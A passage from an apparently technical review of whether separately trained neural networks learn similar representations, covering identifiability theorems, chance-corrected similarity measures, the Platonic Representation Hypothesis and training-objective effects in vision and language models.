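Separately trained networks never agree exactly. Marconato and colleagues also point out that the formula can't give any output a probability of zero, so it can't exactly match data in which some outputs never occur. For example, if each training image has one label with probability 1, a classifier can keep lowering its loss by making its scores more extreme, but it never reaches the optimum.

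Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that near-agreement is not enough. They measure the difference between two sets of probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to cross-entropy:

KL(p, p′) = average over inputs of Σ p(y|x) log [ p(y|x) / p′(y|x) ]

The proof rearranges clusters, and we can do the same with the four images and four labels. In the first network, the images sit at the corners of a square, at (s, c), and each label's output vector is ρ times the position of its image. In the second, the blue circle and the blue square swap corners, and their labels' output vectors swap too. Each image still has its highest score for the correct label. But no matrix maps the first arrangement to the second, because a matrix that keeps the two red corners in place keeps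 every point in place.

| ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 14.1 |

As ρ grows, the KL divergence approaches zero, but the representations don't change. The networks differ only in which wrong labels they make least likely, and KL gives these labels almost no weight because their probabilities are tiny. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation stayed near 0.001.

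They also found rearranged clusters in trained networks. Two ResNet-18 networks with a two-unit last layer had almost the same loss on CIFAR-10 test images (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't guarantee linearly related representations. It is weaker evidence about networks that assign nearly equal probabilities, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. The two-unit layer also forces ten classes to share a plane, where each has only a few neighbours. In a fully collapsed network with a wide last layer, all classes are equally far apart, so swapping two of them is a reflection, which is a linear map.

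### Distances that do guarantee similarity

Guaranteeing that two networks have similar representations requires comparing their log-probabilities without discounting unlikely outputs. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues rescale each network's log-probabilities by their spread, then measure how much the difference between the two networks varies across inputs and across outputs. The largest such variation is the log-likelihood variance distance. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in each representation. Since complete dissimilarity scores about 1, the bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two units and 0.0007 for 768. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee any similarity between their representations.

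Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, propose a simpler alternative, the logit distance d:

d² = average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

where u(x) lists the scores f(x)·g(y) for all outputs, shifted so that they average zero. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the scores along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. In the example of the swapped corners, d² is 8ρ² and μ is 4ρ², so the lower bound is 0 for every ρ. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't produce a false guarantee.

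KL divergence limits the logit distance d only if every probability stays above some floor τ. In that case, d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. For τ = 0.001 the multiplier is about 190,000, so the bound on d² is still about 19 when the divergence is only 0.0001.

The difference matters in distillation, where engineers train a student network to copy a teacher's outputs. The 2026 study trained teachers on images of birds to represent 33 classes and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. Students then learned from the teachers' class outputs alone, using either KL divergence or one of two versions of the logit distance.

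| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy, linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would be right 3% of the time, so the KL student had lost almost all the information about it that a linear probe could read. The networks had the same architecture, and the averages cover 25 students of each kind. Two losses with the same ideal solution can therefore lead to very different representations in practice. But the logit students also ended up closer to their teachers in KL divergence, so the KL students may have done badly partly because their training stopped further from the optimum.

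Networks often agree more closely than these bounds require, and larger networks seem to agree more. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 256 units per layer on a simple two-dimensional task, and the wider networks had more similar probabilities and representations. Roeder and colleagues found that contrastive networks trained on CIFAR-10 became more linearly similar with more data and more units. Architecture does not appear in the theorem, but it can affect how closely real networks approach the theorem's conditions.

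### Earlier layers

Roeder's theorem applies only to the layer that enters the dot product. In line with this, the last layers of four sizes of GPT-2 were more linearly similar than three earlier layers. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, prove a weaker result for earlier layers, which also covers masked autoencoders. If two networks have the same final outputs, their representations at an earlier layer match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

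ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

Here, the layers after it stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the network. The guarantee covers distances and angles, but it weakens quickly as L grows. The square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1. Nelson and colleagues note that the condition is hard to test. Classifiers close to neural collapse probably violate it, because their later layers squeeze images of the same class together.

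### Recovering the factors behind the data

Two networks could agree with each other without representing anything meaningful about the world. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, ask when a classifier's representation matches the hidden factors that produced its inputs, such as an object's position or size. They prove that it does so up to a linear map, under these assumptions:

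- The factors form a point z on a sphere, and a continuous function turns each z into a different input.
- Each class c has a central direction v on the sphere, and its points cluster around v with density proportional to exp(κ v·z), where κ sets how tight the cluster is.
- The central directions are varied enough to span the space, which is a form of the diversity condition.
- Training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy.

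The result is easiest to understand through Roeder's proof. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns the density into the probability of each class:

p(c|z) = exp(κ v·z) / Σ exp(κ v′·z), summed over all classes

The formula for these probabilities has the same form as the network's formula, with z as the representation and κv as the output vector. A network that matches the probabilities must therefore have f(x) = Az.

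The theorem seems to contradict neural collapse, in which differences within a class disappear, because the two rest on different assumptions about labels. In Reizinger and colleagues' model the classes overlap, so an input between two clusters could belong to either, and the network has to represent the input's position to get the probabilities right. The theory of neural collapse assumes that every training image has one certain label, so position within the class doesn't help. Whether a classifier should discard differences within a class depends partly on how uncertain the labels are.

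In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear regression on the representation recovered the factors with an R² of 0.998 in five dimensions and 0.82 in twenty. Raising κ from 10 to 50 in five dimensions reduced R² to 0.66. We would expect this drop from the comparison with neural collapse, because very tight clusters make the labels nearly certain. Reizinger and colleagues explain it differently, by how densely the samples crowd around each centre.

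They also trained a fully connected network and a ResNet-18 to name the object in simple rendered scenes. In one dataset, Shapes 3D, the correlation between the object's true size and a linear prediction of it was 0.89 for the fully connected network, 0.99 for the ResNet-18 and 0.21 for raw pixels. But this dataset has only four object shapes, too few for the theorem to guarantee the result, and the comparison did not include untrained networks. Some of the information may have been linearly readable before training, as it was in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

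A test on ImageNet photographs included both trained and untrained networks. Linear probes on a trained ResNet-50 and a trained transformer identified most of the properties that people had annotated, such as an object's texture or shape, better than chance. Probes could read brightness even from the untrained networks. The annotations are yes-or-no judgements and probably not the true factors behind the photographs, so the test is stronger evidence that the properties are linearly readable than that the networks recovered those factors.

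## Do models trained on different objectives converge on one representation?

Roeder's theorem explains why two networks can agree up to a linear map if they share an objective. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue much more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here the shadows are images and captions, and capable models are supposed to recover the same structure from both.

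If the hypothesis is right, the training objective affects a model's representation less as models improve. The differences that earlier experiments found between representations trained on different objectives would then be typical of models too small, or trained too narrowly, to have converged.

### Images and captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, which they grouped by how well linear probes on them performed on 19 classification tasks. They then measured the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap between models in each group, using 1,000 photographs and ten neighbours per photograph. Groups that performed better on the tasks had more overlap.

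However, 60 of the 78 models are ResNets trained with contrastive losses on dozens of image collections, some of them synthetic. The weak models' representations may therefore differ because the models were trained on very different images. With so many contrastive models, the comparison also provides little evidence about differences between objectives.

The second comparison was between vision models and language models. A language model can't take a photograph as input, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten images nearest to it in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, and counted how many of these images and captions were from the same pairs. They did this for every pairing of layers and kept the highest score.

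The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the scores reached only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

The training objective still affected how similar the representations were. CLIP, which learns from captions, matched language models more closely than the other vision models did, and fine-tuning it to classify ImageNet photographs weakened the match. The hypothesis predicts that the gap between objectives will close, but rising similarity among all kinds of model doesn't show that it is closing.

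Huh and colleagues also used a language model to shorten detailed captions to various lengths, and found that the more detailed versions gave higher agreement. They suggest that two models can converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information. For example, a photograph can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Why might models converge?

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only has to name the shape of the four coloured images can drop colour, but one that also has to name the colour can't. This is a good reason to expect general-purpose models to keep similar information, but a weaker reason to expect similar distances, because a network can name both features whether it gives more weight to shape or to colour.

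The second reason is capacity. If several objectives have the same best representation, larger networks should come closer to it, whatever their architecture. This argument assumes that the objectives share an optimum, but the examples of contrastive learning with different augmentations show that they need not.

The third reason is that deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow as networks get larger. But what counts as simple may depend on the architecture. In experiments by Movahedi and colleagues, whether a network used a line or a ring to classify its inputs depended on which directions it responded to strongly before training.

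Convergence does seem to require some such preference. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) describes a mathematical model, based on a deep linear network, in which the hypothesis can hold exactly, but most of the model's lowest-loss solutions are not platonic. For example, in a linear network with two layers, W₁ and W₂, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ for any invertible matrix M leaves the output unchanged but stretches or rotates the representation between the layers. The loss is the same for all these solutions, so if trained networks agree, something else about training must favour the shared one.

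Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument about what the shared representation might be. Suppose a contrastive network learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. Under certain conditions, its best representation satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] + constant

where p(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information, and it is positive when two observations occur together more often than chance would predict.

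For example, suppose the four coloured shapes are equally common. Near any circle, each of the two circles has a 40% chance of appearing and each of the two squares a 10% chance, and the reverse holds near a square. The pointwise mutual information is log(0.4/0.25) = 0.47 for two images of the same shape and log(0.1/0.25) = −0.92 for two of different shapes. Adding a constant of 0.22 gives dot products of about 0.69 and −0.69, which match those of the shape-only representation apart from scale.

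If every image has exactly one description and every description fits exactly one image, two descriptions occur together as often as the images they describe. A contrastive network trained on the text would therefore learn the same dot products as one trained on the images. Huh and colleagues found some support for this in a study of colour. They arranged colours by how often the colours occur near each other in photographs, and the result roughly matched the arrangement from language models. Both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours.

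The one-to-one assumption is unrealistic, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, because most captions leave out much of the image. A more serious limitation for the question of objectives is that the argument considers different data but only one objective. Both networks have to learn which observations occur together, and different training pairs would lead to a different geometry, as in the SimCLR example. The argument therefore explains why image and text models could agree, but not why networks with different objectives should.

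Huh and colleagues also accept that specialised systems may never converge. A model that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. Even among general models, some of the agreement could arise because researchers often aim for human-like performance and choose designs that suit the same hardware.

### Similarity by chance

Whether an overlap of 0.16 is high or low depends on what unrelated representations would score. Gröger and colleagues prove that for neighbour overlap this chance level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. Each input has n − 1 possible neighbours, so if the two representations are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in the second has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the first. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about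 0.01. A score of 0.16 is therefore low on a scale from 0 to 1 but about 16 times the chance level.

CKA has a much higher chance level, and it depends on the width of the networks. The numerator of linear CKA adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. Even if the networks are unrelated, these covariances are never exactly zero in a finite sample, and squaring makes them all positive. Wider networks have more of them to add up. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of units. If both networks have d units with independent Gaussian activations, it is approximately d/(n + d), which gives these values:

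| Inputs | Units in each network | Linear CKA by chance | Neighbour overlap by chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1,024 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so their chance level is lower than this formula suggests. But the problem also appears in trained networks. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to exceed chance rose with the networks' combined width (r = 0.88).

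Width inflates CKA even when two networks are similar. In one of Gröger and colleagues' examples, the true CKA could be 0.25, but if the number of inputs stays the same, the measured value approaches 1 as the networks get wider. Using more inputs reduces the inflation, so it should be smaller in Ciernik and colleagues' comparison of 64 vision models, which used up to 10,000 images, than in studies that used about a thousand.

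Depth causes a separate problem when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 possible pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be well above their average. In simulations with unrelated models, the highest CKA was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, and both can raise raw scores regardless of what the models have learned.

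### What survives the correction?

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by shuffling. They keep one model's representations in order, randomly reassign the other's to different inputs, and compute the score again. Shuffling preserves the width and shape of both representations but breaks the link between them. After several hundred repetitions, they take the score that only 5% of the results exceed as a threshold t and calculate

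corrected score = (score − t) / (1 − t)

with negative values set to 0. When they report the best pair of layers, they shuffle all of a model's layers in the same way and take the highest score from each repetition, so the threshold allows for the search as well.

If two models have a CKA of 0.70 and the threshold is 0.65, the corrected score is 0.05/0.35, or 0.14. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.014 gives a corrected score of 0.15, so these two very different raw scores are about equally far above chance.

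The four coloured images show why the number of inputs matters. The shape-only representation has a CKA of 1 with itself, but if the images in one copy are shuffled at random, the two circles still end up grouped together a third of the time, and the CKA is again 1. Even a perfect score on these images would therefore be no evidence that two networks are related.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the method of Huh and colleagues. The table shows the correlation between the language model's ability and its similarity to the vision model. Unbiased CKA already removes some of the inflation, and Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of points can be rotated onto another.

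| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbour overlap is almost unchanged, which is strong evidence that width and depth did not produce it. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in overall geometry largely disappears. That describes the result for unbiased CKA well, but linear CKA still shows a moderate correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so vision and language models share some overall geometry, but there is no clear evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

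Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Their evidence about distances is that a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close points showed no agreement after correction. But at the narrowest setting, two points a distance of 1 apart have a similarity of exp(−50), or practically zero. The measure then compares each point with little except itself, and the raw scores were near 1 for all the models, so it is a poor test of whether distances agree.

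### Neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on how similar each pair is. If the two measures disagree, either difference could be the reason. The paper therefore measures relations and distances separately, at both the local and the global scale.

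For global relations, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. The tree starts with the shortest link and repeatedly adds the next shortest, skipping any link between points that are already connected. Four points at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line give three links, each between neighbours on the line. Moving the points to 0, 2, 3 and 4 changes the distances but leaves the same three links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

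You et al. tested the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, with the same kind of correction for chance. Both neighbour overlap and tree overlap generally rose with model size, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across pairs. They concluded that models converge on global relations as well as local ones.

However, the tree captures less global structure than this suggests. It always includes the link between each point and its nearest neighbour, and at most two points can share such a link, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. Some of the very high correlation therefore follows from how the measures are defined. You et al. note that individual links can be short and that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

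To bring in distances, they gave each shared relation a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. The table shows what this means for two sizes of mismatch and how much of the original score the model pairs kept on average.

| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 1% | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Local score kept | Global score kept |
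|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | Below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The fall to less than 6% is less dramatic than it looks, because at that setting even a 10% mismatch counts as almost complete disagreement. A typical mismatch of 10% would produce about the same figures as those for τ = 0.1. But a mismatch that small may not be much evidence of agreement, since distances between points in many dimensions tend to be similar anyway.

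The trend with model size is better evidence. When You and colleagues required closer agreement on distances, the advantage of larger models shrank at both the local and global scales, and statistical tests confirmed this for both vision and language models. They found the same pattern with a different definition of distance and in comparisons of video with text. Relations therefore converge more clearly than distances do, and this distinction seems to matter more than the one between local and global structure. A gap between the scales appeared mainly under the strictest requirements. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of the pairs still agreed more than chance locally, compared with 40.2% globally.

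Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation. They model a representation as

f(x) = A(z ∘ m) + noise

where z lists which attributes an input has, m is the weight of each attribute, and the columns of A are the attributes' directions. The list z is the same for every network, while m and A depend on the architecture and training, including the objective.

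Suppose a cat has four attributes and shares three with a dog but only one with a lorry. If one network represents the attributes as perpendicular directions, gives the four equal weight and scales every representation to length 1, the cat is 0.71 from the dog and 1.22 from the lorry. In a second network that gives twice as much squared weight to the attribute only the cat has, the distances are 0.81 and 1.25. The dog is the cat's nearest neighbour in both networks, but the distances differ.

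This works only if the weights don't vary too much. If one network weights shape three times as heavily as colour and another does the reverse, the four coloured images have different nearest neighbours in the two networks. An objective can therefore still change the neighbourhoods, as in the contrastive examples with different augmentations. Bangachev and colleagues use the same model to explain that networks with similar objectives tend to agree more because they give the attributes similar weights.

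Some experiments support the idea of shared attributes. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. These sparse versions often matched more closely across images and text than the original representations did.

Bangachev and colleagues also dispute Gröger and colleagues' explanation of why wider networks have higher CKA scores. They argue that real representations are too structured for calculations about random activations to apply. In their account, a wider network has room for its attribute directions to be more nearly perpendicular, which reduces interference between attributes and makes networks more alike. Across 30 models, they found that attribute directions were closer to perpendicular in wider networks.

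Both effects could be real. The shuffling correction uses the networks' actual activations instead of assuming random ones, and any genuine increase in similarity should survive it. Most of the trend in CKA did not survive, which suggests that chance accounts for much of width's effect in those comparisons.

### Agreement about what?

Even a perfect match between two models' representations would not show that the models had converged on a representation of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) connects this to a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog and when it sees a horse in poor light, the correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs or "dogs and badly lit horses". Similarity scores are also based on correlations, so they can show that two models organise their inputs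 in the same way but not what that organisation represents. Landau and Keren argue that finding that out would require examining how the rest of the model uses those states.

Two networks that collapsed completely on the same random labels would represent their training images in perfectly matching ways without having learned anything in common about the world. Huh and colleagues' results are more interesting because they compare image and text models, which are trained on different targets. But people chose both the photographs and the captions, so the similarity could reflect what people notice and describe.

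### Which features recur across 162 vision models?

One way to learn more is to look at what the shared features are. Mahner, Roth and colleagues, in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, did this for 162 vision models, using 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories. For each model, they computed how similar every two photographs were in the layer before the output and stored the results in a table S. They then looked for a smaller table W, with one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers, such that

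S ≈ WWᵀ

Each column is a dimension, and each number in it is how strongly one photograph expresses that dimension. A dimension might have high values for photographs of animals, for example, or of round red things.

Mahner and colleagues measured how widely each dimension recurs by matching each model's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model and averaging the squared cosine between matching dimensions. They call this average the dimension's universality. Because the dimensions contain no negative numbers, even unrelated ones have a positive cosine. For example, if one dimension is 1 for circles and another is 1 for red images, their squared cosine over the four coloured images is 0.25. Mahner and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the photographs. The corrected scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically reached 0.84, so even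 the most widely shared dimensions recur imperfectly across models.

They then averaged each model's scores and compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. In the table, ω² estimates the share of variation in universality that the grouping explains, and g is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations.

| What varies | Models compared | Size of effect | p, corrected |
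|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet-1k classifiers | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Training task | 23 ResNet-50s, same images | ω² = 0.60 | Below 0.001 |
| Self-supervised method (contrastive or not) | 10 ResNet-50s | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| SimCLR, CLIP or both combined | 9 transformers, same images | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k | 12 models, matched by architecture | g = −0.18 | Above 0.99 |

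The training tasks come from the Taskonomy collection of 25 networks, two of which Mahner and colleagues left out of the test because each was the only one of its kind. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on three-dimensional, geometric and two-dimensional tasks. This is the best-controlled comparison of objectives in the study, and the effect is large. However, every group's average score was low, between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole set of models.

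Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor, whether architecture, objective or training data, accounts for universality. Their results show that no simple rule covers every model, but they are weaker evidence that the objective doesn't matter. The two non-significant contrasts of objective involve only ten and nine models, and both estimated effects are large. Tests on so few models can easily miss a real difference. The correction for multiple tests also multiplies each p-value by five, the number of tests. Without this correction, the p-value would be about 0.013 for the contrast between self-supervised methods and about 0.09 for the contrast involving CLIP.

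The evidence on architecture is also uncertain, since the uncorrected p-value is about 0.07. But that comparison includes many more models, and its estimated effect is much smaller than those for the objectives. On these figures, the objective is more likely than the type of architecture to substantially affect how widely a model's dimensions recur.

Seven CLIP models with the same architecture and objective but different training data varied significantly less in universality than seven models chosen at random. Mahner and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of training data matters little. It also suggests that something the CLIP models share, such as their objective, architecture or size, helps determine universality. In another comparison, however, very narrow training data did seem to matter. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models trained on varied objects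 scored 0.102 to 0.106.

Universality also depends on which models are in the set. At least 64 of the 162 are classifiers trained on ImageNet, so a network with a similar objective has more models to match. This could partly explain why the Taskonomy networks trained to recognise objects scored highest. Leaving out whole families of models changed the ranking only moderately (ρ = 0.83), so the make-up of the set probably isn't the whole explanation.

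These results also fit poorly with a simple version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If better models converge, their dimensions should recur in more models, but universality had almost no correlation with the number of parameters (r = 0.08) or with ImageNet accuracy (ρ = −0.04, for 101 models). The two studies used different measures, and the models Huh and colleagues compared may have differed more in ability, since some were trained on synthetic images.

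### Shared dimensions are easier to interpret

Mahner and colleagues asked people to label 1,059 representative dimensions. Raters saw the 64 photographs with the highest values on each dimension and judged whether they shared a meaning, a visual appearance, both or neither. The majority label was "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions but only 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% had a shared meaning, with or without a shared appearance.

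The ratings involve some judgement, and individual raters typically agreed with the majority label 67% of the time. But a measure that doesn't depend on raters gave a similar result. About 78% of the variation in the most shared tenth of dimensions was between object categories, while about 71% of the variation in the least shared tenth was among photographs of the same category.

Models with more universal dimensions (those shared with other models) were also better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques (r = 0.74) and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects (r = 0.76). When researchers changed the objective of nine existing models by training them further to match human judgements of similarity, the dimensions of eight became more universal.

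Dimensions that few other models share, most of which people could not interpret, still contribute about as much to a model's geometry as widely shared ones. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the model's similarities between photographs. A dimension's contribution had almost no correlation with how widely other models shared it (ρ = 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions).

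## Does the pattern hold in language models?

Most of the controlled comparisons so far involve images or speech. The effect of the objective is harder to study in language models because, although published models may differ in their layers, size and training text, most are trained to predict the next token from the tokens before it.

The main alternative is masked prediction, but switching to it usually changes the architecture too, as it did in the speech models. A next-token transformer needs causal attention, which gives each position information only from itself and earlier positions. A transformer trained on masked prediction normally has bidirectional attention, which covers the whole text. Transformers with causal attention are called decoders, and those with bidirectional attention are called encoders. In the sentence "The red shape is a circle", a next-token model at "red" has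 to predict "shape" from "The red" alone, while a masked model that has to fill in "red" can use both "The" and "shape is a circle". Their representations of that position will differ partly because of the task and partly because of the words available.

The evidence for language models is much weaker than for speech or vision. Chung and colleagues could train a recurrent network and a transformer on the same recordings with the same objective, then change the objective. The language studies hold at most one factor fixed, mostly in small models, and several measure task scores or individual features instead of distances.

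### Same text, different objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, came closest to isolating the effect of the training objective. They trained one transformer architecture separately on next-token prediction, masked prediction and translation, using the same initial weights and sentences each time. They compared the networks layer by layer using a form of canonical correlation analysis. Networks trained on different objectives differed much more than networks trained on the same objective from different random starts.

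The translation and masked networks were more similar to each other than to the next-token network. Voita and colleagues give two possible reasons, which the comparison can't separate. Both tasks concern the current word, which the network has to translate or restore, and both networks have access to the whole sentence.

Voita and colleagues estimated how much information each layer's representation carries about the token at its own position. In the masked network, this information fell through the lower layers and recovered in the top two, where the network has to produce the token. In the translation network, it fell slightly and did not recover. Both networks had bidirectional attention, so the attention pattern can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the objective affects what the upper layers represent.

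Published models show a similar pattern. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared several families, including ELMo, an early recurrent model that predicts words in both directions. One version of ELMo has transformer layers instead of recurrent ones. Its representations were more similar to those of the recurrent versions and GPT, a next-token transformer, than to those of BERT, which learns by masked prediction, or XLNet, which predicts tokens in varying orders. BERT and XLNet are also transformers, so this result supports the agreement version of the claim.

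But the families also learned from different text, and some of the resemblance within families existed before training. When Wu and colleagues compared networks with random weights, models from the GPT-2 family were more similar to each other than to those from the XLNet family. These networks had not been trained on any objective, so the similarity must come from their design.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair have the same layers, training text and training procedure, and differ only in objective and attention pattern. The encoders were better at classification and search, and the decoders were better at generating text.

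These differences persisted after Weller and colleagues trained the decoders on masked prediction for another 50 billion tokens. A decoder with 1 billion parameters still did worse than an encoder with 400 million at judging whether one sentence follows from another. These are task scores, so they don't show how the representations differ. Others could measure the geometry using the more than 200 checkpoints the team released, but comparing the paired encoders and decoders can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the attention pattern.

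### What an earlier objective leaves behind

A network's objective can also change during training. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that next-token training followed by masked training produced better encoders than masked training alone. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, examined how such a switch affects the representations.

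Two copies of each existing encoder were trained further on French and English biomedical text. One copy trained on masked prediction throughout. The other switched to next-token prediction with causal attention, then returned to masked prediction with bidirectional attention. Both copies ended with the same architecture, attention pattern and objective, and had trained on the same text.

For each layer, Touchent and de la Clergerie compared the effect of the detour with the effect of changing the random seed:

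ratio = [1 − CKA(detour, masked)] / [1 − CKA(masked, masked with another seed)]

The ratio was between 5 and 44 in the first eight of the 22 layers and close to 1 in the rest. Even a small change can produce a high ratio if changing the seed has little effect. For example, the ratio would be 44 if CKA were 0.999 between seeds and 0.956 after the detour. However, the plots of 1 − CKA show large changes in the low layers after the detour but not after a change of seed. These changes persisted even when the final masked phase was about as long as the detour.

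The change in the low layers also affected performance. The French encoder's average score on eight medical tasks was 61.6% with the detour and 58.9% without it. Freezing the first eight layers during the detour gave a score of 59.3%, while freezing the next seven instead gave 61.2%.

In the ResNets that Grigg and colleagues compared, the objective mainly changed the last few blocks. In the language models compared here, its clearest effect was in the first third of the network. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the detour also changed the attention pattern. The middle and deep layers also varied so much between seeds that an effect there would be hard to detect. Over the whole network, 1 − CKA was 0.565 between the detour and masked versions and 0.497 between two masked versions with different seeds.

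The detour shows that a network's geometry depends on its earlier training as well as its current objective, even when the architecture is the same. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger example in diffusion language models, which learn to restore a whole corrupted text instead of predicting one token after another.

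One study compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. LLaDA was trained on a diffusion objective from the start, Qwen2.5 was trained to predict the next token, and Dream-7B started from Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained on diffusion. For each token, the study measured the cosine similarity between its representations in consecutive layers. In LLaDA this similarity stayed above 0.95 through the first 13 layers, so those layers barely changed the direction of the representation. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream-7B had such a plateau, and Dream-7B's profile closely followed Qwen2.5's.

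Because of this difference, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems when Goel and colleagues skipped six layers, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42% when they skipped four. They attribute LLaDA's redundant layers to its objective. But Dream-7B also trained on diffusion and lacks the plateau, so the objective alone can't produce it. The team could find no other model of LLaDA's size trained on diffusion from scratch, and LLaDA also differs from Qwen2.5 in its training data and attention pattern. The measure also describes how much each layer changes a representation, so it gives little information about which inputs are close together.

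### Mamba and transformers

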